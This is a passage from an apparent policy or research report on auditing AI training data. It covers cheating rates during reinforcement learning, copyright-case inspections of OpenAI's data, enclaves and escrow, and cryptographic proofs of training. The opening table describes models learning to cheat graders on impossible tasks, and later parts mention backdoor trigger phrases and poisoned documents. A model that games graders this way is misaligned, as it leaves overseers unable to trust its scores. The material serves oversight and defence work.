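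| Kind of task | Honest passes, start → end | Cheating, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but possible | 5% → 75% | 1% → 15% |
| Impossible to solve honestly | 0% → 0% | 1% → 60% |

An auditor who sampled attempts from the first day would see one cheat in a hundred and might consider it a minor problem. By the end of training, cheating would be the most common result on the impossible tasks, even though their wording had not changed. Real training only approximates the formula, but an auditor should still read attempts from several points in the run, with extra weight on those that scored highly.

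The auditor can also test the graders, much as with filters for poisoned text. People would write honest solutions and several kinds of cheats, then count how many cheats each grader accepts. If a grader is a language model, the auditor needs the exact version and its instructions, because a later version might score the same attempt differently. Rescoring a sample of saved attempts would show whether the logged rewards came from the graders the developer handed over.

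The attempts take up too little storage space to justify discarding them. If a developer trained on 100,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, and every attempt was 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 64 billion tokens, or roughly 250 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A person reading nonstop would need about 365 years to read it all, so software would have to do most of the reading and people would check a sample.

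## Court-ordered inspection of training data in copyright cases

Lawyers suing AI developers have already searched private training data on a large scale. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for training models on its articles without permission, and the Daily News and other publishers followed. In discovery, the stage before a US trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, the publishers asked which of their articles OpenAI had trained on. OpenAI replied that they could search the training data themselves, under rules that the two sides negotiated and a judge approved.

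### The inspection room

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York signed the *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* on 4 October 2024. It set the rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data. OpenAI kept the data on a host computer, and inspectors reached it from a secured laptop in a locked room, either at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or at another site the company chose. OpenAI also had to give them a directory of the data in advance, with brief notes on its layout and how to search it.

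| | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | Only those cleared to see "attorneys' eyes only" material, named five business days ahead; they showed photo ID and signed a log each day |
| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, though automated searches could run overnight with notice |
| Tools | OpenAI's search tools, plus any others that inspectors had a licence for, delivered seven days ahead and OpenAI approved |
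| Notes | File names, counts of matches and match scores, but no training text |
| Copies | "Reasonable and limited portions" for use in court papers |
| Monitoring | OpenAI could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying |

An "attorneys' eyes only" label normally keeps a document from the other side's employees. Outside lawyers and hired experts could therefore search the data, but a Times editor probably could not. Inspectors left their phones and drives outside. To request a copy of a passage, they saved it in a folder called "Print Request", with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to provide the copy or object, and the judge would settle any remaining dispute.

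The publishers paid for extra software and for their own lawyers, experts and travel. OpenAI supplied the computers and technical support.

A safety auditor could adopt most of these rules, but the one about tools would spoil some tests. It covers files as well as programs, so an auditor who wanted to test a filter on private documents would have to give them to the developer a week early.

In March 2025, the court approved a second *Stipulation and Order* (2025), which covered data that Microsoft had used to post-train OpenAI's models. Its rules were almost identical to the first set but did not require a directory. Outsiders have therefore had court-approved access to data from both stages of training.

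### Searching for 20 million works

The publishers and OpenAI described the first weeks of the inspection in a joint letter to Judge Wang on 1 November 2024. The publishers had given OpenAI the titles, authors, web addresses and full text of the nearly 20 million works on their list. OpenAI had made several hundred terabytes of text available for them to search. At about four bytes per token, 300 terabytes would be 75 trillion tokens, five times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The collection probably included datasets for several models, or several copies of the same text.

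By the date of the letter, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days inspecting the training data. They had found millions of the publishers' works and did not know how many more there were. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and accused OpenAI of refusing them some software and shutting down searches that were still running.

OpenAI blamed the publishers' consultants for overloading the file system with badly formed searches. It complained that they had submitted hundreds of irrelevant software requests, including some for map and audio processing programs and some for programs that do not exist. OpenAI said that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly and that the disruptions stopped once the consultants learned to manage the machine's resources.

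The publishers wanted OpenAI to do the work instead and state which articles it had used for each of eight model families, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. They sent the company formal statements to admit or deny, almost 500 million by OpenAI's count, or about 25 for each work.

According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024), the publishers had spent more than 150 hours since the start of November searching the training data on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of them. The company recovered most of the files, but not the folder structure and file names that would have connected each match to its place in the data.

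MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that the publishers told the court they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, but they had to repeat weeks of work. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports OpenAI's account that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's settings and that the affected drive was only meant for temporary storage. Both accounts could be true. An auditor could reduce the risk by backing up results each day to a drive that stays in the developer's building but the developer cannot alter.

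### OpenAI's own searches

The publishers did the searching themselves because OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. In July 2026, the news plaintiffs alleged that this was false and asked the court to penalise the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to their motion, OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how models repeat text from their training data (regurgitation).

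The publishers had noticed the name "Giraffe" in OpenAI's documents and source code. They say they learned what the project involved only in April 2026, at the second deposition of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco. The judge had ordered the second deposition because Monaco was poorly prepared for the first. Most of his testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check the publishers' description of it.

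OpenAI disputes that description. In February 2025, it told the publishers that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched their request. In its August 2026 reply to the motion, it accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company called the disputed conduct routine for a hard-fought case.

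An auditor should ask for the developer's existing searches and tools before starting new searches, and should question the staff who built them. In their case against OpenAI, the publishers learned more about the company's ability to search its data from one employee's testimony than from weeks in the inspection room.

A second dispute in the same motion concerns 78 million ChatGPT conversations that the publishers spent months trying to obtain. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that the files had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers suspect that OpenAI either buried the dataset or did not know it was there. An auditor who has every file may still be unable to find the important ones, so the directory needs a description of what each dataset is and how the developer used it.

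### Pirated books and deleted datasets

Authors and music publishers have sued Anthropic in separate cases. In February 2025, the authors agreed to an inspection procedure in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), which provided for a secure room, a computer without internet access and a directory of the training data. That July, in a public order in the authors' case, Judge William Alsup discussed how Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download books from LibGen, a large collection of pirated works.

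The music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics. They told the court hearing their case that they discovered the copying only through Alsup's order and that LibGen contained more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). In September, a judge granted part of their request for Anthropic's BitTorrent records in an *Order Granting in Part and Deferring in Part Discovery Dispute* (2025).

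Two sets of lawyers were therefore investigating the same company's data at the same time, and one did not know what the other had found. Protective orders make this likely because they limit who may see evidence and how they may use it. A regulator that received every auditor's confidential findings could avoid the problem.

In the authors' case against OpenAI, the company has deleted two book datasets that the authors have been asking about, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI (2025) told the court that none of its currently available models had trained on books from LibGen. Nobody can test this claim by searching deleted datasets, so the authors turned to the company's internal messages. Class Plaintiffs (2025) report that the court rejected most of OpenAI's claims of legal privilege over 20 documents. *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL* (Konnath, 2025) reports that Judge Wang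 then ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their communications about the deleted datasets.

Those messages might explain why OpenAI deleted the data, but a safety auditor looking for planted documents would need to search the data itself. The developer would therefore have to start keeping it before anyone had a reason to ask for it.

### Objections on burden, security and privacy

Developers have objected that finding all the relevant data would take too much work. In a declaration for OpenAI, Ryder (2024) said that the company had employed many hundreds of researchers, each of whom had run many experiments, and that a single language model could go through hundreds or thousands of versions. According to the declaration, collecting the data and documentation for everything that might count as a "model" would take months or years.

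Courts have mostly responded by narrowing the request. In the music publishers' case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) limited inquiries about models older than Claude 1 to models that had been trained on the publishers' lyrics and then used to train a public version of Claude. A safety auditor could likewise start with one released model and trace its data back. Even so, developers have sometimes had to hand over large amounts of data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a California court's January 2025 order requiring OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset.

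To protect that dataset from theft, the court had the parties write a new security plan and file it under seal, keeping it out of the public record. Secure rooms serve the same purpose elsewhere. Judges have been less willing to keep information about training from the public. In July 2025, Judge Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained "highly sensitive technological markers", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

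The privacy dispute has been over records of ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers wanted to search for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million conversations, arguing in a letter quoted by Willison (2025) that courts do not let people suing Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. An auditor would face the same privacy issue with any user conversations in a training corpus.

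Judge Wang rejected the objection twice. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since it would remove identifying details and a protective order covered the records. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He considered the privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case because users had chosen to share their conversations with OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

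The first version OpenAI delivered contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called it unusable. A later version had fewer, but the publishers complained that it still hid some of their names and web domains. Similar redaction could also defeat a search for poisoned data. In one of the backdoor experiments described earlier, the poisoned documents all contained the same web address, which a privacy tool might remove.

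### Access without publication

Developers often describe training data as a trade secret, and xAI has challenged California's disclosure law on constitutional grounds. But showing data to a few experts under restrictions is very different from publishing it. By November 2024, lawyers or consultants for at least five groups of plaintiffs had inspected OpenAI's data. OpenAI complained about them in the joint letter but did not allege a leak. This is modest evidence that restricted inspection is safe, since the inspections had been running for only a few months and a leak might go unnoticed. But the inspectors worked for people who were suing OpenAI, so a developer would find it hard to argue that an independent auditor under similar restrictions posed a greater risk.

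Safety auditors would want to see things that copyright lawyers do not need, such as the exact mixture of sources, the filters and the reward models. Competitors could probably learn more from these than from a list of newspaper articles. Auditors would also need to face penalties for breaking confidentiality. A judge can punish anyone who breaches a protective order, but a developer whose auditor broke a private contract would have to sue.

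The public learns little from this arrangement. The publishers have said publicly that they found millions of their works, but readers of the motion cannot see what Monaco said about OpenAI's search tools. If a case settles before trial, much of the evidence may stay sealed permanently. An auditor could agree beforehand on what to publish, such as the sample size, the search's recall and the number of problems found.

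### How a safety audit differs

The publishers had a much easier search than a safety auditor would. They knew the exact text of every work on their list. A single match was enough to show that a work was in the data, so their search could miss half the copies and still be useful. A safety auditor often has to support the conclusion that a corpus contains no weapons instructions or planted documents, without a complete list of what to look for.

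A judge has far more power to compel evidence than any auditor the six companies hire under the White House accord. Judge Wang has already forced OpenAI to produce a witness a second time, and the publishers have asked for repayment of their costs and for an instruction telling the jury to accept certain facts as established. But the process is slow. The publishers first asked for the evidence in February 2024 and questioned Monaco for the second time in April 2026, after at least 14 motions and 11 hearings by their own count. By then GPT-4o, the newest model on their list, was almost two years old. An audit meant to inform a decision on whether to release a model could not take that long.

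The publishers stand to gain if they find copying, so they have good reason to keep searching when OpenAI is unhelpful, but no reason to publicise evidence in OpenAI's favour. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has an incentive to stop looking early. To remedy this, a regulator could choose the auditor and the developer could pay into a common fund.

Neither side's incentives establish whether the data provided for inspection was the data that trained the models. OpenAI promised to provide the pretraining data "that it locates after a reasonable search", and the inspection rules let it add more if it found any. The publishers could question witnesses about omissions, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. But the rules did not require technical evidence, such as a hash recorded at the time of training, linking the files on the host computer to a particular model.

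## Remote queries and data escrow: the EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

The publishers' lawyers had to visit a locked room to search OpenAI's data. With a remote query, an auditor instead sends a program to the developer. The developer runs it on the data and returns only the results it has approved. Two non-profits, EleutherAI and OpenMined, have demonstrated this on a training dataset. EleutherAI, which trains and studies open language models, hosted the data as a developer would. OpenMined supplied PySyft, its software for analysing data without seeing it.

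### Searching a hidden dataset

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most came from public collections, mainly ordinary web text. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) added a non-public set with a lot of sensitive information about three biological agents: *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The team chose these fairly benign agents to stand in for more dangerous ones.

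The example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two servers. The outside evaluator can reach one, which contains only mock data: invented documents with the same structure as the real ones. The other sits inside the developer's network and holds the real data. The demonstration went as follows:

1. The evaluator studied the mock data to learn what a query could ask for.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
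3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data and inspected the results.
5. The evaluator received a summary, but none of the documents.

The program used a common way of ranking documents, TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. In its basic form, a document's score for a search term is

score = (times the term appears in the document) × ln(N ÷ n)

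where N is the number of documents in the dataset and n is the number that contain the term. In 200,000 documents, a term that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in only 20 has a weight of 9.2.

EleutherAI published the same results as OpenMined:

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
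| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The two groups think "subtilis" did best because people write it in fewer ways than they write the other agents' names. RSV is also short for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which may explain some of the false matches. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and reagents.

These figures rest on very few documents. The RSV search returned about 60 documents, of which six or seven were relevant, and the whole dataset contained roughly 11 relevant documents. With so few, the true recall for similar documents could be from about 30% to 80%.

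The groups wanted only a yes-or-no answer on whether the dataset contained documents about each agent, and the search gave the right answer all three times. But they knew that AISI had supplied documents about all three. A "no" would be harder to trust because, with a recall of 0.57, a search would miss a single influenza document 43% of the time, and would miss all of three such documents about 8% of the time if the misses were independent.

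EleutherAI could inspect the results because the evaluation flagged only about 60 documents. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the same share would be 3 million, far too many for a developer's staff to check before releasing a count.

### What the evaluator had to take on trust

EleutherAI controlled both the program and the results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then, owners could approve or deny every question. In 2023, for example, the video site Dailymotion let outside researchers use PySyft to test whether its recommendations disproportionately favoured sexually suggestive videos. The researchers found that the recommendations did not. A company that expected a worse answer could have refused the question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could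 require companies to accept important research projects.

A developer has good reason to review an auditor's code, because a malicious program could hide passages of text in what looks like a table of counts. The two sides could agree that the developer may reject a program only if it would leak data, and that an outside expert will settle disputes.

By reviewing the code, the developer also learns what the auditor is looking for. A dishonest developer could read a query about a particular toxin and delete the matching documents before running it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of external evaluation are especially poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

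The auditor also can't easily measure recall on hidden data. EleutherAI and OpenMined could do so only because they already knew which documents were dangerous, and they advise evaluators to test their searches beforehand on other data. An auditor could get a rough estimate by running two different searches. Suppose they find 500 and 400 relevant documents, with 320 in common. The first search found 320 of the 400 documents the second one found, so its recall is about 80%, and the corpus contains about 625 relevant documents. The estimate will be too optimistic if both searches tend to miss the same documents, as two keyword searches probably would. Someone with access to the documents must also confirm which matches are relevant.

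The evaluator had no proof that EleutherAI had run the program on the real dataset. A dishonest developer could use a cleaned copy or report a lower number. The two groups acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares PySyft with other tools, reports that PySyft's results lose their connection to the code that produced them, so an auditor would have to keep a separate record of which program gave each result.

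### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can fix some of these problems. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip can also produce a signed report of the software running inside, known as an attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check one:

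1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software records a hash of the next before handing over control.
3. The outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The number shows that the report is new.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the software that both sides agreed to run, and sends private data only if they match.

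The hashes are useful only if outsiders know which software they belong to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes.

An auditor with an enclave no longer has to trust the developer to run the right program or report the right result. The auditor can also keep part of the query secret. In the method Trask and colleagues describe, each side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. An enclave could also serve as the neutral computer suggested earlier for testing a developer's filter on the auditor's private documents.

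The signed report can cover the dataset as well as the program. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an enclave to calculate statistics about BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. The report included hashes of the dataset and the result, so an outsider could confirm that a particular program had produced that result from that data. When the whole dataset fitted in the enclave's memory, the hashing took about 3 seconds in a job of more than five and a half hours. When the program fetched records from an unprotected disk as it needed them, hashing each one increased the running time by 74%, from 332 minutes to 577. An auditor scanning a large corpus could avoid most of that extra time by loading the corpus in pieces that fit in memory. At the speed of the first test, one machine would take about 12 hours to hash 80 terabytes.

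### Enclaves in use

Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined tested a secure enclave in 2024, using a public model and five rows of public data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

A later pilot used confidential material. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and a non-profit called AVERI had tested one of Google's Gemini models in an enclave. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions.

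In their technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge how much the testers still had to trust Google. The testers could not inspect all the code that ran the model or independently rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and Google ran the cloud computers. Much of the evidence that the testers' questions had stayed secret therefore came from the company whose model they were testing.

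The pilot tested a model, not a training corpus, but an enclave should also be fast enough for auditing a corpus. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) puts the usual slowdown at 5–7%, rising to 33–38% when auditors also record the model's internal activity. Their company sells enclave hosting, so it benefits from low figures. A 7% slowdown would add about $40,000 to the $560,000 estimated earlier for a full scan with a language model. Developers would probably have to adapt their systems first. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no documentation from Anthropic or OpenAI that they run their models in enclaves for customers.

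### Attacks on enclaves

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke current enclaves from Intel and AMD with less than $1,000 of equipment. They connected a device between the processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys. With a key from an Intel machine, they could forge attestations. They also passed Nvidia's check for protected graphics chips while running programs without protection.

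The attack requires physical access to the computer, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect customers to trust whoever runs the data centre. An auditor cannot assume this trust if the developer runs the data centre. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) forged attestations with software alone, but only on the first generation of AMD chips with this kind of enclave.

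An auditor could reduce these risks by using newer chips in a data centre that neither side controls. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each side can choose which result to trust. But every extra enclave is another place from which the data could leak.

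### What to deposit in escrow, and when

Even a perfect enclave runs the auditor's program on whatever data the developer loads, which could be a copy cleaned years after training. With data escrow, the developer deposits a copy of the training data around the time of training with a neutral party, who keeps it closed until an agreed event. Software suppliers already deposit source code in escrow with an agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt.

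A developer that deposits each part of the corpus as that part comes into use has less time to tidy up the data and less reason to expect a particular question about it. The sizes below assume 20 trillion tokens, about 10 billion documents and 4 bytes of text per token.

| Deposit | When | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, if ten times as long as the filtered text | Before filtering | 800 terabytes |
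| Filtered text | Before pretraining | 80 terabytes |
| Provenance records, at 200 bytes per document | With the text | 2 terabytes |
| Order in which the model saw the documents | During pretraining | 80 gigabytes for each pass |
| Saved reinforcement learning attempts, as in the earlier example | During post-training | 250 gigabytes |

The filtered text is about 80 terabytes and would fit on four 20-terabyte hard disks. It is ten times the size of the Common Pile, an openly licensed text dataset that the Open Source Initiative's *Building Public Data for LLMs* puts at 8 terabytes. Storing three copies of the filtered text would cost about $58,000 a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

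Images and video take far more space. Five billion images at 100 kilobytes each would need 500 terabytes, and 10 million hours of video at a gigabyte an hour would need 10,000 terabytes. For video, the escrow holder might keep only a hash of each file and require the developer to keep the files. If the developer later deleted a file, the holder could prove that it was missing but not what it had contained.

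The holder should also check that the deposit is readable, since an encrypted file of random characters looks much like an encrypted corpus. An auditor could pick pieces at random and have the developer decrypt them. If 1% of the pieces were junk, a sample of 300 would include at least one junk piece about 95% of the time. Showing that the model trained on the deposited data would still require the commitments and proofs described in the next section.

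### Who holds the copy

A commercial escrow agent could hold the data, but one that depends on a few developers for its income might be reluctant to open a deposit against their wishes. A regulator has more authority, but some developers would not trust a government with their users' conversations.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a public body that could keep a copy of training data for auditors, although their main aim was to share the profits of AI more widely. Their national data trust would scrape the web, collect human feedback data, and license both to commercial developers for a share of revenue. It would document its data and look for poisoned and illicit material. An auditor could consult the trust's own copy of anything a developer got from it, but the trust would have no copy of text the developer generated itself or secretly took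 from elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues expect the trust to be expensive and warn that companies and governments might try to control it. A government could, for example, press the trust to remove politically inconvenient facts from the data. They recommend strict conflict-of-interest rules, independence like that of a central bank, and funding from the developers' payments. An escrow holder would need similar protection, though it could be much smaller because it would not have to collect the data.

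### Splitting the key and opening the deposit

The developer can encrypt the deposit so that the holder cannot read it alone, then divide the key among several parties. In a standard method, Shamir's secret sharing, the key is the number *s* in the equation of a line:

y = s + ax

The developer chooses *a* at random and gives each party one point on the line. Suppose the key is 42 and *a* is 5. The escrow holder gets the point at x = 1, which is 47, the regulator gets 52 at x = 2, and the developer gets 57 at x = 3. Together, the holder and the regulator can see that the line rises by 5 at each step and count back to 42. A line from any starting value could pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

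Any two of the three parties can therefore open the deposit, even if the developer refuses or someone loses a share. To require three parties, the developer would use a parabola instead of a line. A rule requiring all parties to agree would give the developer a veto. Whoever combines the shares has the whole key, so it is safest to combine them inside an enclave that erases the key afterwards.

The agreement should list the events that permit opening the deposit, such as a serious incident involving the model, a credible report of a backdoor, a court order or the developer's bankruptcy. Most would not require reading the whole corpus. If a researcher found a trigger phrase, for example, an auditor could search for that phrase in an enclave and receive only the matching documents and their provenance records. The agreement should also name who decides whether an event has occurred, and set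 a deadline. Otherwise the developer could argue over access for years, as happened in the copyright cases.

### The hazards of keeping a copy

A holder with several developers' corpora would be an attractive target for thieves. Encryption and split keys would help as long as the deposits stayed closed. The holder could use a separate site and a different key for the hazardous documents that filters had removed, and let fewer people search them.

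The raw data may also include images that are illegal to possess. Encryption would stop the holder's staff from seeing them, but might not make it legal to store them. Unless the holder had clear legal permission, the developer would have to remove known illegal images before the deposit and record each removal, so that an auditor could see where the deposited data differed from the original.

The developer may have to delete some data, because European law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data, and a licence for a news archive may require deletion when it ends. The developer could encrypt each document with a separate key, so that destroying one key makes one document unreadable without changing the rest. This works only if nobody keeps a copy of the key. Keys of 32 bytes for 10 billion documents would take up only 320 gigabytes. An independent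 person should approve each deletion, because a developer could otherwise use a privacy request as a pretext for removing an embarrassing document.

Copyright may be the hardest problem. VIADUCT's *From Scraping to Sharing* (2026) notes that widely used web collections such as Common Crawl contain copyrighted works. A deposit creates another copy of those works, which may need the owners' permission or a legal exception. It also preserves evidence that the owners could use in court. If OpenAI had deposited Books1 and Books2, the authors suing it could have asked a judge for access to them. Developers therefore have a reason to deposit as little as possible. Legislators could reassure them by allowing deposits to be used only in safety investigations, but authors and publishers would then object that the law was hiding proof of copying.

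## Proving which data trained the model: commitments, replay and zero-knowledge proofs

A deposit in escrow can show what data a developer had on a given date, but not that the developer trained its model on that data. The easiest check is to query the finished model, since models memorize some of their training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data.

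### What a model's answers reveal

Membership inference on a single document barely beats guessing, partly because a model usually sees each document only once in pretraining. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) therefore pooled weak evidence from whole datasets. They had a model predict the next token at chosen points in a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with excerpts from three similar documents placed in front. The excerpts usually improved predictions on unfamiliar text but tended to worsen them on text the model had memorised.

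The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse. In a patent that one small open model had seen in training, the excerpts spoiled 11 correct predictions and fixed 2 wrong ones, a score of 0.85. In a newer patent, they spoiled 1 and fixed 10, a score of 0.09.

With 16 points in each of 100 documents, the test needs at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models whose training data is known, a dataset used in training scored higher than an unused one about 95% of the time. The unused datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the test may have partly detected how recent the text was.

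The test did much worse on frontier models. For Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets they had very probably seen scored about the same as text from 2026. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were unusable because the models mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the document. Lau and colleagues suggest that the best models already predict ordinary text so well that the excerpts change few predictions. If so, the test will get weaker as models improve. It also requires users to be able to write the start of the model's answer, a feature some providers have withdrawn.

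Even a perfect test of this kind would require the auditor to have the text already, as a newspaper has its own articles. To detect undeclared data, such as an archive that the developer never mentioned, the auditor needs records from the training run.

### Committing to a corpus

Those records are useful only if the developer cannot rewrite them later. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptographic commitment as binding, meaning the developer cannot open it to two different datasets, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the data from it.

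A single hash of the whole corpus is binding, but an auditor would need the whole corpus to check it. A Merkle tree, which hashes the documents in pairs, lets the auditor check one document at a time. The table shows a tree for four documents, with two-character codes in place of real hashes, which are usually 64 characters long.

| Document | Hash of the document | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
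| A | 3f | 5e | d4 |
| B | a2 | | |
| C | 91 | b7 | |
| D | 0c | | |

Suppose the corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D, which hash to 3f, a2, 91 and 0c. The developer joins 3f to a2 and hashes the result to get 5e, then does the same with 91 and 0c to get b7. It joins 5e to b7 and hashes again to get the root, d4, which is all it publishes. To prove later that C was in the corpus, it gives the auditor C, 0c and 5e. The auditor hashes C to get 91, combines that with 0c to get b7, and combines 5e with b7. If the result is d4, C was in the corpus. A forger would need a different document that led to the same root, and nobody knows how to find one for a good hash function.

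The proof for one document grows very slowly with the size of the corpus. For 10 billion documents it takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

When the auditor checked C, they also learned 0c, the hash of document D, and could test guesses about D by hashing each guess and comparing the result with 0c. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing prevents this.

A tree can also prove that a document is absent if the developer sorts the plain hashes, here into the order 0c, 3f, 91, a2. A document with hash 50 would fall between 3f and 91, so the developer can prove its absence by showing that those two are neighbours. The auditor would first have to confirm that the whole list is sorted, and the proof rules out only exact copies of the document.

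A commitment proves only that two sets of files are the same, not that the model trained on those files and no others. It also doesn't show anything about quality, since a corpus full of weapons manuals produces a root that looks like any other. If the developer publishes the root after training, it could have computed that root from a cleaned copy of the data.

### Checking a training transcript

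The auditor still needs to verify that the committed data produced the model's weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem Proof-of-Training-Data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their method, the developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, its order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

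One way to fake a transcript is to find an innocent dataset that could have led to the same weights. Earlier research had shown how to craft or reorder training examples so that each update pushes the weights in a chosen direction. To block this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed for the run from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, the d's are the documents, and r is a random number the developer chooses so it can run more than one experiment. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document reshuffles the whole corpus, so a forger writing a document cannot know what the weights will be when the model reaches it. A developer that saves a special data mixture for the end of pretraining can compute a new seed for that stage.

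The auditor also looks for signs that the model learned from the declared documents. For each document in a sample, the auditor calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation jumps at the first checkpoint after the model sees a document, then fades. This is why a transcript is so much more informative than a finished model, which has had most of its training to forget. Invented checkpoints lack the jump. If the developer claimed to use documents that it had skipped, those documents also show no jump, and the test could detect a segment from which 5% of the data was missing. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

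An auditor can't test undeclared documents in this way, because nobody has provided them. To find them, the auditor must replay part of the training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the declared data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly, because graphics chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore accepts a difference that is small relative to how far the weights moved between the checkpoints.

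Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with 18 checkpoints. In some runs they secretly added data to one segment, either 5% more from a collection of code or 50% more ordinary web text. The memorisation test did not detect the added data, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay confirmed that the declared data could not account for the change.

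The seed and memorisation tests use 1.3% of the computing used for training when the auditor samples 1% of the documents, and replay requires more. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions, so it cannot yet find inserted backdoors or copyright violations. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset for calculating the seed.

### How many segments to replay

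If the auditor replays randomly chosen segments, the formula used earlier for sampling documents gives the chance of replaying at least one altered segment. The table shows this chance for a run divided into 10,000 equal segments.

| Altered segments | Chance with 300 replays | Chance with 3,000 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | 97% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 3% | 30% |

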